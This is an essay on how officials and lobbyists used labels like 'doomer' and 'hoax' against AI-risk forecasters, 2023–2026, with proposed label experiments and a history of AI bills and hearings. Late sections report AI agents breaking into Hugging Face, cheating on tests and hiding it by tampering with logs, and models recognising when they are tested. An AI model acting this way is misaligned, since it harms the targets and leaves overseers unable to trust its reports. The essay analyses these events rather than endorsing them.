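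People who use such labels may benefit even when the target loses nothing. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarizes experiments in which participants read about a politician caught in a scandal. Politicians who called the story misinformation kept much more support than those who stayed silent. An AI company that dismisses a warning as "just doomer talk" might benefit in the same way. Because the comparison was with silence, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from alleging misinformation and how much from responding at all.

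### An experiment on the labels themselves

To test this directly, researchers could reuse the invented forecaster Dana Reyes and her 2028 forecast about software engineering. They would write one short news article about the forecast and randomly vary four things.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The 2028 date only | The date plus a 20% chance of catastrophe this century |
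| Speaker | Reyes runs a safety nonprofit | Reyes runs an AI company |
| Word | "AI forecaster" | "AI doomer" |
| Criticism | None | A professor says coding agents fail on long projects |

Combining them gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 articles. In this factorial experiment, every reader counts towards every comparison. Half of all readers see "doomer", whatever else is in their article, so researchers can compare them with the other half. They can also check whether the word harms a nonprofit researcher more than a company head, and whether it has any further effect once the professor has given a reason. "Hype" and "alarmist" would need separate runs, with "hype" applied to the forecast rather than to Reyes.

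Afterwards, readers would estimate the probability that the 2028 forecast comes true and the probability of a catastrophe. They would then say how much they trust Reyes and whether they support compulsory safety tests. Asking about the forecast and the forecaster separately would show whether Wood was right to suspect that labels damage trust in people more than belief in their claims. The question about tests matters because Engagious found that support for them did not depend on fear of catastrophe.

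The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. For a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that is 392 in each group, or 784 in total. But suppose that "doomer" lowers trust in the nonprofit researcher by 0.25 and in the company head by 0.15. The average effect is still 0.2, while the difference between the speakers is only 0.1, and it depends on comparing four groups instead of two. Detecting it takes about 3,136 people in each of the four, or 12,544 altogether. That is 16 times as many, which is the figure Egelhofer mentions in warning readers not to lean too heavily on results of this kind. It is also more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies combined.

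Researchers could recruit fewer participants if each participant read several articles about different forecasters. But participants who see "doomer" in one article and "forecaster" in the next may guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers.

A label may also change little at first but affect how people interpret what they learn later, a possibility Wood discusses. To test this, researchers could contact the same readers a month afterwards and show them all an ambiguous report, in which an AI finishes one large software project and fails at another. If those who had read about a "doomer" were more likely to say that the report counted against Reyes, the label would have had a delayed effect that a questionnaire on the first day would have missed.

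A second experiment would let readers choose the word, as the later studies by Douglas and colleagues did. The article would leave a blank before Reyes's name, and readers would fill it from a list that includes "expert", "forecaster", "alarmist" and "doomer". The researchers would vary her job, whether most of her past forecasts came true, and whether she supports a licensing law for AI companies. If readers chose "doomer" mostly when her record was bad, they would be judging her accuracy, but if the choice depended on her job or politics, they would be judging which side she is on. Journalists and legislative staff might choose differently from the general public, so the experiment would be worth running on them too, if enough agreed to take part.

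## How officials and lobbyists used the labels

In August 2025 David Sacks said that events had proved the "doomers" wrong. A year later he suggested that a researcher's resignation had been staged to frighten the public. Other American officials also shifted from disputing forecasts to questioning the forecasters' motives. The shift was uneven, and most of the statements came during a fight over a particular kind of rule.

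### Suspicion before 2026

The British prime minister Rishi Sunak rejected the label "alarmist" in advance but still acted on the risks of AI. In a speech in October 2023, a week before hosting a summit on AI safety, he described the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI, then added that he didn't want to be alarmist and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. In the same speech he announced a government institute to test advanced models.

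In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also suggested that when large incumbents ask for safety rules, governments should ask who benefits. He raised this suspicion about motives six months before Sacks declared the forecasts of rapid progress wrong.

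In a post on X on October 14, 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means that a company shapes rules to its own advantage. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

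Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. The essay described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media's summary, it advised AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns. This is a mild request, and Sacks did not call anything in the essay false in his post.

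Anthropic's leaders answered politely. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei said in a statement quoted by Crypto News Navigator that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing". Market Briefs quotes another line, about "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". The investor Reid Hoffman more bluntly called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and accused some other labs of disregarding safety, Fortune (2025) reported. His firm had invested in Anthropic, so his praise is open to the same objection about financial interest as Amodei's warnings.

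In November Sacks extended his criticism from one company to a movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports a post in which he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and the groups they fund. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", a term for arms makers and generals with a shared interest in high spending. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors connected with effective altruism. He called this funding "propaganda money". As evidence that it had worked, he cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

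The donations are real, but the survey is poor evidence of what they achieved. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the budgets of American nonprofits, and two months later Sacks himself said that optimism about AI was a lot lower in Western countries generally. Some of the money also went to technical research, including, according to Roytburg, work at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the donations had caused a wave of fear about "Godlike" AI, people should mainly fear that, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that they worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. The studies of news coverage and the tests of campaign messages support his claim.

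Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that AI had "enormous potential" as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of those risks. Adelstein replied more directly that wealthy people agreeing about a danger is no reason to doubt it.

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the West and that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" America could lose the AI race. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, introduced these remarks as an attack on the "AI doomer mindset", which was Bove's own phrase. Sacks was defending the policy of President Trump, who had signed an executive order in December to weaken state controls on AI. Sacks also objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on building data centres. Bove points out that Ron DeSantis,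 the Republican governor of Florida, wanted limits on data centres too, so the "pessimism" was not confined to one party.

### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model made the administration's position harder to maintain. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House was worried enough to consider oversight of the most advanced models before release. Trump then watered down a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in frontier AI. The argument against regulation now depended on AI improving extremely fast, and the remaining dispute was about how dangerous it was.

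On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving because AI might wipe out humanity. His post went viral, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he thought companies were not acting responsibly and warned that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

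Sacks had by then left his White House post, but he co-chaired the president's science council and still had direct access to Trump. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that within days of the resignation, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the reaction to it was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

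On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and to a July cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That period ends in September 2027, but the forecast will be hard to check if no swarm attempts a takeover, because it concerns only what a swarm could do. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

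Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. He opposed a system of government approval and wanted the companies disciplined through product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product does harm. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe had already chosen liability, with strict rules due to start on December 9, 2026. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the public's fear, "I think this is becoming a panic". By September 16 he was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

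The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had already offered a less dramatic explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He wrote that many people had raised the alarm about AI over the years, but few outsiders had noticed. By September, he argued, the Hugging Face attack and a series of mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen, and "fear sells". He did not welcome the result, because he thought some of the most extreme views of the risk had reached the public. His account explains the timing without coordination, though it doesn't rule coordination out.

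Trump went further than Sacks. In posts on September 14 he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and himself the "Hoax Buster", and compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes a post that ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers". Unlike "doomer", "traitor" accuses people of a crime, which the government Trump runs is responsible for prosecuting. Vance backed him, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

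The administration sometimes acted as if the danger were real. Trump boasted in the same posts that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that officials were quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

On October 3, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership." Told that executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He evidently took some of the risk seriously. Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that he had discussed rogue AI agents with a Chinese vice premier, and that the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about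 serious AI incidents. The phrase "without solutions" was unfair, because the executives had proposed slower development, government oversight and an international agreement. But he could fairly have objected that most of these proposals required somebody else to act.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Target | Policy at stake | Who supposedly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sacks | "Regulatory capture", "fear-mongering" | Anthropic | State AI laws | Anthropic |
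| November 2025 | Sacks | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Donors and nonprofits | Strict regulation or pauses | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Sacks | "Fit of pessimism" | Western opinion, state lawmakers | State laws, a data centre moratorium | Nobody |
| September 2026 | Sacks and co-hosts | "Psyop" | The reaction to Coxon | A slowdown, federal oversight | Makers of closed models, one side in the election |
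| September 2026 | Trump | "HOAX", "SICK conspiracy" | Amodei, Democrats, critics of data centres | Federal oversight | China |
| October 2026 | Bessent | "Alarmism without solutions" | Heads of AI labs | Federal regulation | Nobody |

The supposed beneficiary of the warnings keeps changing. That would be reasonable if the officials were describing separate schemes, but they presented little evidence for any of them beyond the fact that the warnings were convenient for somebody.

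### Whether a scheme needs a false forecast

Anthropic could be pursuing regulatory capture with a forecast that is correct. "Hoax" and "fear-mongering", by contrast, imply that the fear is unwarranted. Sacks made both kinds of accusation in one sentence of his October post, and a reader who accepts that Anthropic would gain from regulation may not notice that the post gives no evidence or argument against the forecast.

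Some invented numbers show how far evidence of a motive can go. Suppose a listener gives a certain AI danger a 20% chance of being real, and then hears a company warn about it. If the danger is real, the company would give the warning 90% of the time. Let *f* be the chance that it would give the warning anyway, with no real danger. Then

P(danger is real, given the warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*)

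For an honest and careful company, *f* might be 0.1, and the warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 69%. If *f* is 0.5, the estimate rises only to 31%. For a schemer who would warn regardless, *f* is 0.9 and the estimate stays at 20%. Proof of a scheme can therefore cancel the warning's effect, but it can't lower the estimate below 20%, so Trump would need evidence about AI to justify the label "hoax".

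A regulatory capture strategy also doesn't explain why Coxon would give up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world. Sacks's suggestion that somebody orchestrated the resignation would explain it, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

Even as an objection to a law, the accusation of scheming is incomplete. If the danger is large, a rule that happens to favour Anthropic might still be worth having, and the sensible response would be to redesign it to favour Anthropic less. The rule has only drawbacks if there is no danger, so officials who want no new rules at all need the older argument that the forecasts are wrong.

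Trump and Sacks also contradict each other about the motive. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not help it capture its market, which is the motive Sacks alleges. Stocks slipped on the morning of Trump's posts on the prospect of a slower build-out, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to cost the industry money. The two positions are partly compatible, because a rule can hurt every company but hurt the leaders least, though someone would have to show that a particular rule does this.

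### The best case for the officials

Some rules burden small companies more than large ones. If a law required $10 million a year of safety testing, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $15 million would spend two-thirds. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a revenue threshold, as California did in SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which considerably weakens the October charge about startups.

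A threshold does less to protect open models, and the capture argument is strongest for them. They compete with closed models at a fraction of the price, so a closed lab would gain a great deal from a rule that made releasing them illegal or very risky, and it would probably justify the rule as a safety measure. Officials are right to examine such proposals skeptically, whatever they think of superintelligence.

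Officials and lobbyists who call these forecasts alarmist can also point to earlier alarms. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei and Clark then worked, held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks primitive, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later and no disaster followed. Companies have also trained many models far stronger than GPT-4 since the pause letter of 2023, and civilization has not collapsed.

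Past false alarms should make people somewhat less trusting of the next alarm, but not by much. OpenAI described its decision on GPT-2 as a precaution, and the pause letter contained no prediction of disaster by any date. Most people who expect catastrophe expect it from systems more capable than today's, so they roughly predicted that weaker ones would be harmless. Some smaller warnings have also come true, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. A record of false alarms, however long, is evidence that the forecasters are wrong, but not that they are scheming.

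A criticism from the other side of the debate may damage Amodei more. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that he expected "powerful AI" within a year or two, yet proposed starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules later. SB 53, a light measure, passed almost three years after ChatGPT came out. At that pace, binding rules would come after powerful AI. Transformer concluded that Amodei was asking for too little, but a sceptical official could equally conclude that he did not believe his own timeline. His September 2026 call for a slowdown fits that timeline much better.

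The remaining challenge, from Sacks and Bessent, is why executives who are so frightened don't just slow down. Suppose that two labs both put the chance of disaster at 10% if they race and 2% if they both slow down. If only one slows down, the chance might fall to 9%, and that lab would lose its customers and its influence over later developments. An executive could sincerely believe in the danger, keep racing, and ask the government to make every lab slow down together. Refusing to slow down unilaterally is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. Critics can still reasonably ask what a company would give up without a guarantee from its rivals, and a lab that would give up nothing deserves less trust.

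Bessent applies the same reasoning to countries. In the interview in which he told the labs to slow down, he also said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." If it would be foolish for the United States to slow down without China, it is hard to see why Anthropic should slow down without OpenAI.

Product liability is a more constructive answer than "slow down", since it gives companies a reason to be careful without giving incumbents a licence that others lack. It works well for harms that a company can afford to compensate. Amodei described damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which could exceed what a company can pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Whether liability is enough therefore depends on how bad the worst case could be, a question that people used words like "panic" to try to settle.

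### Campaign money and labels in return

Opponents of regulation also have a funded network. Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump nonprofit led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, planned to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Sacks endorsed the group, which, according to Basu, aimed to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules. By the end of March, planned election spending by the industry and its allies had passed $300 million. The donors Weiss-Blatt studied gave more than $1 billion, but over many years and for research as well as advocacy.

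Another group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with over $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes state-by-state regulation, which fits poorly with the theory that the big labs are scheming to be regulated. In a New York congressional primary, an affiliated group attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of a state AI safety bill, over his former employer's work for immigration enforcement rather than over AI. One race proves little, but the group evidently did not think calling him a doomer was the best way to win votes. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

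Sacks's colleagues on the president's science council include Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who both have large investments in AI. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump's direct contact with technology leaders had widened America's lead.

The targets of these accusations eventually made their own. In September, Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. He charged that companies had played down the danger for their own benefit, the opposite of what Sacks had accused him of. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) made the "psyop" accusation against the other side. He described long threads on X "exposing" people who warn about AI and tabloid articles that looked as if they might have been planted, and argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting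 much of this material. He conceded that well-funded groups were also working hard to spread the message about AI risk.

None of these replies included a label as convenient as "doomer". The nearest equivalent is "accelerationist", for someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible, but some of the people it describes willingly use it for themselves. Reporters use both words. Basu wrote of Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine" and, in a story unflattering to the president, also used "AI doomers" and "the AI safety panic" without quotation marks. Basu reports that some people inside the AI labs now fear that any warning about catastrophic risk will count as opposition to Trump.

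## What the labels did in hearings and bills

Opponents of American bills on advanced AI called supporters doomers or alarmists, and some of the bills failed, but none clearly failed because of the labels. Other factors usually explain lawmakers' votes at least as well, including company lobbying, competition with China and the dispute over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. The labels could still have had an indirect effect, by giving politicians a handy way to express positions they already held or by pushing sponsors to talk about dangers less frightening than extinction.

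### The Senate hearings of 2023

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement came out with his signature, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus and an IBM executive. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, quoted an old remark by Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term worry, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman hadn't said what he feared most.

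Blumenthal had reinterpreted a forecast of extinction as one about employment without mocking anyone. Lawmakers who preferred to talk about jobs in later years may simply have been doing the same, because employment affects voters directly and few of them think about superintelligence.

In July the same subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter. Amodei warned that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years. Blumenthal himself brought up science fiction, to insist that the dangers were no longer fictional. That September he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a legislative framework that included a licensing body. The warnings had apparently persuaded the two senators who ran the hearings, though Congress never passed their framework.

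The Senate also heard from sceptics. Its majority leader held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" in autumn 2023, where one speaker came from ITIF, the think tank that had given its Luddite Award to "alarmists". According to ITIF's *Senate AI Forums Wrap for 2023 This Week* (2023), its analyst Hodan Omaar wanted policymakers to "remain clear-eyed in discussions around doomsday scenarios", a mild criticism of those scenarios.

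The witness list was very different in May 2025, when Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on winning the AI race. He invited Altman and executives from Microsoft and two other technology companies, but no academics. Altman, who had asked for licences in 2023, now said it would be disastrous to require government approval before a release. Republicans had won the Senate since the earlier hearing, and OpenAI had changed its position. This hearing was also held by a different committee, and its subject was China. These changes are enough to explain the new list without assuming that the "doomer" label kept anyone out.

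### California's two bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is the bill that labels most plausibly helped to defeat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would mainly have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener stressed that the duties covered only companies spending over $100 million on training a large model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

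Critics called the bill's prominent backers "AI doomers", and Yann LeCun of Meta described existential risk as an illusion promoted by delusional think tanks. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected in milder terms that Wiener had focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

Wiener weakened SB 1047 in August 2024. He dropped a proposed new agency and removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm. These were the clearest changes to the bill, and they closely followed what Anthropic had lobbied for. Many people would class Anthropic with the doomers, since its leaders took the risk of catastrophe seriously. After the amendments, the company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it still found parts of the text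 "concerning or ambiguous".

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He did not call the danger imaginary. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote in the veto message, which Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes at length. He had two main complaints about the design:

- The bill regulated models by their size and cost. Newsom warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
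- It ignored how people used a model. In Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he objects that strict standards would cover "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was a risky one.

The complaint about small models is nearly the opposite of the opponents' "science fiction" argument, since it implies that Wiener had left out some of the danger. Newsom came closer to the opponents when he said, as quoted by Legal Dive, that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". At a technology conference two weeks before the veto, he had also drawn Lofgren's distinction between AI's demonstrable and hypothetical risks.

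The governor therefore seems to have heard a politely worded version of the critics' argument. But he was also hearing that the bill would damage the state's economy. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* reports that OpenAI had argued it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". A governor with national ambitions and a large technology industry in his state could have vetoed SB 1047 for that reason alone, and nobody outside his office can say how much each argument influenced him.

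Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had criticised SB 1047, and other academics to study the risks of advanced models. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, and in September he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law now requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for disasters.

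Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that he did not think catastrophe was science fiction. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it lists an AI evading its developer's control as one possible cause. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their safeguards, if that makes a catastrophe much more likely. Opponents had ridiculed these scenarios a year earlier, and Wiener got them into law by asking less of companies.

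It is debatable how much less SB 53 requires than the vetoed SB 1047. thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the vetoed bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53's requirements are similar. On that view, liability mattered most, and companies have many reasons to fight liability whatever they believe about superintelligence.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are central to both laws and to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

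### The attempt to bar state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

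The tally overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove preemption once the deal had collapsed. Still, preemption lost, and its supporters were the people most likely to complain about doomers. They argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Blackburn argued that technology companies would exploit children, artists and conservatives. Republican governors defended states' right to pass their own laws.

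Extinction had little to do with the debate over the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, came closest to an argument about timelines when she objected that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her objection rests on uncertainty, so a person could accept it whether they expect superintelligence or have no idea what to expect.

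The "doomer" label would have been hard to apply convincingly to a coalition of governors, country musicians and children's charities. David Sacks's post declaring that "Doomer narratives were wrong" also can't have influenced the Senate vote, because it came more than five weeks later. Officials used the word more after they lost that vote, perhaps because they needed a new argument for the same policy.

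Supporters of preemption have since asked for less. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the two were doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, which suggests there was little room for any federal bill.

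Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks rewriting the draft. The new version, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covered, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Capitol Releases reports that this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. The main revision of the year's most important House bill was therefore a bargain over federal and state power, which did not require anyone to settle whether AI might kill everyone.

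### An attack and a kill switch

House members were already uneasy about AI in April 2026. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a subcommittee roundtable that month as turning "toward the existential". Members of both parties listed their fears, several of which were fairly practical. One Democrat worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and a Republican asked whether AI-generated pornography of real people should be illegal. Another Republican feared that an AI might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force.

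In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The government could also order a shutdown, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

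The ability to switch a model off was one of the main duties in SB 1047. Two years after critics had dismissed that bill's backers as doomers, a Texas Republican was sponsoring the same idea in Congress. Forecasters had not become more respectable in the meantime, at least in Washington, but an AI had attacked a company. This is the clearest sign in the legislative record that an event can outweigh a label. (It doesn't show that the attack produced every bill of that summer. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, but had been working on it since before the attack.)

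### Republican doubts in September 2026

After Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, reporters asked Republicans in Congress what they made of the warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) and Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, quote seven who had doubts. Most of them questioned the companies' motives:

- Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their market dominance. Rent-seeking means using political influence to gain money without producing anything.
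- Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when companies had asked him for regulation as governor, they meant they wanted no competition. He added that "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family".
- Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered if the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell.
- Representative Brad Knott, also of North Carolina, distrusted big businesses that "leverage big government to suppress competition".

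Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist at New York University, came closest to disputing a forecast. He saw "a false sense of urgency" and thought the hyperbole was "misplaced right now". He also questioned motives, saying that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, so something else must be going on. Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jimmy Patronis of Florida mainly doubted that Congress understood AI well enough to regulate it.

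None of the seven names a failed prediction or gives a date by which the warnings should have come true. It would be unfair to expect that from a senator interviewed in a lift, and reporters had picked whoever was available and willing to talk. But several of these members were less dismissive than the headlines suggested. Scott took the possibility of deadly AI seriously enough to say that nobody should build it. Budd wanted engineers to focus on safety but not slow down, because China wasn't slowing down. Patronis expected AI to cure cancer but also said it "needs a kill switch."

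Obernolte disagreed with his colleagues and wanted Congress to act soon, before a "Chernobyl moment". He thought Trump's "hoax" posts were aimed at excessive regulation rather than at all oversight, a generous reading that was also useful to a Republican with a bill to pass. Mike Lawler of New York, who was promoting a bill to help organisations identify, monitor and cut off AI agents on their networks, told reporters that it wasn't "about stopping AI or stifling innovation". He probably expected to be accused of wanting to do so.

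Cruz tried to bar state AI laws more than a year before he described the executives' warnings as rent-seeking. His suspicion may be sincere and even correct, but it can't be the source of his opposition to regulation, which came first.

Democrats used the same vocabulary for the opposite purpose. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote on September 13 that AI was "science fiction come to life". He was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", whereas their support for it made Cruz suspicious.

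### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. A technology site had introduced him in January as a "Leading AI Doomsayer". Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, had titled the hearing "Rogue AI". The other witnesses were Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the law professor Paul Ohm and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation.

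The July attack was the main subject of the hearing. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

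In his spoken statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said humans would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. He called this "a recipe for disaster" but did not say how likely disaster was. He also said that models increasingly understand when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence about how they will behave in new situations.

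He asked for two things. Companies should disclose far more about incidents, since METR had investigated only one of several and had spent just six days at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI should also cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. That is a fivefold cut. If the computing power available for research otherwise grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the rate Aschenbrenner used for training runs, the cut would set it back by

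log₁₀(5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years

This figure is rough, because research budgets may not grow at the same rate as training runs, and researchers would use their remaining computing power more efficiently. But it suggests that even a drastic cut would delay progress by only a year or two.

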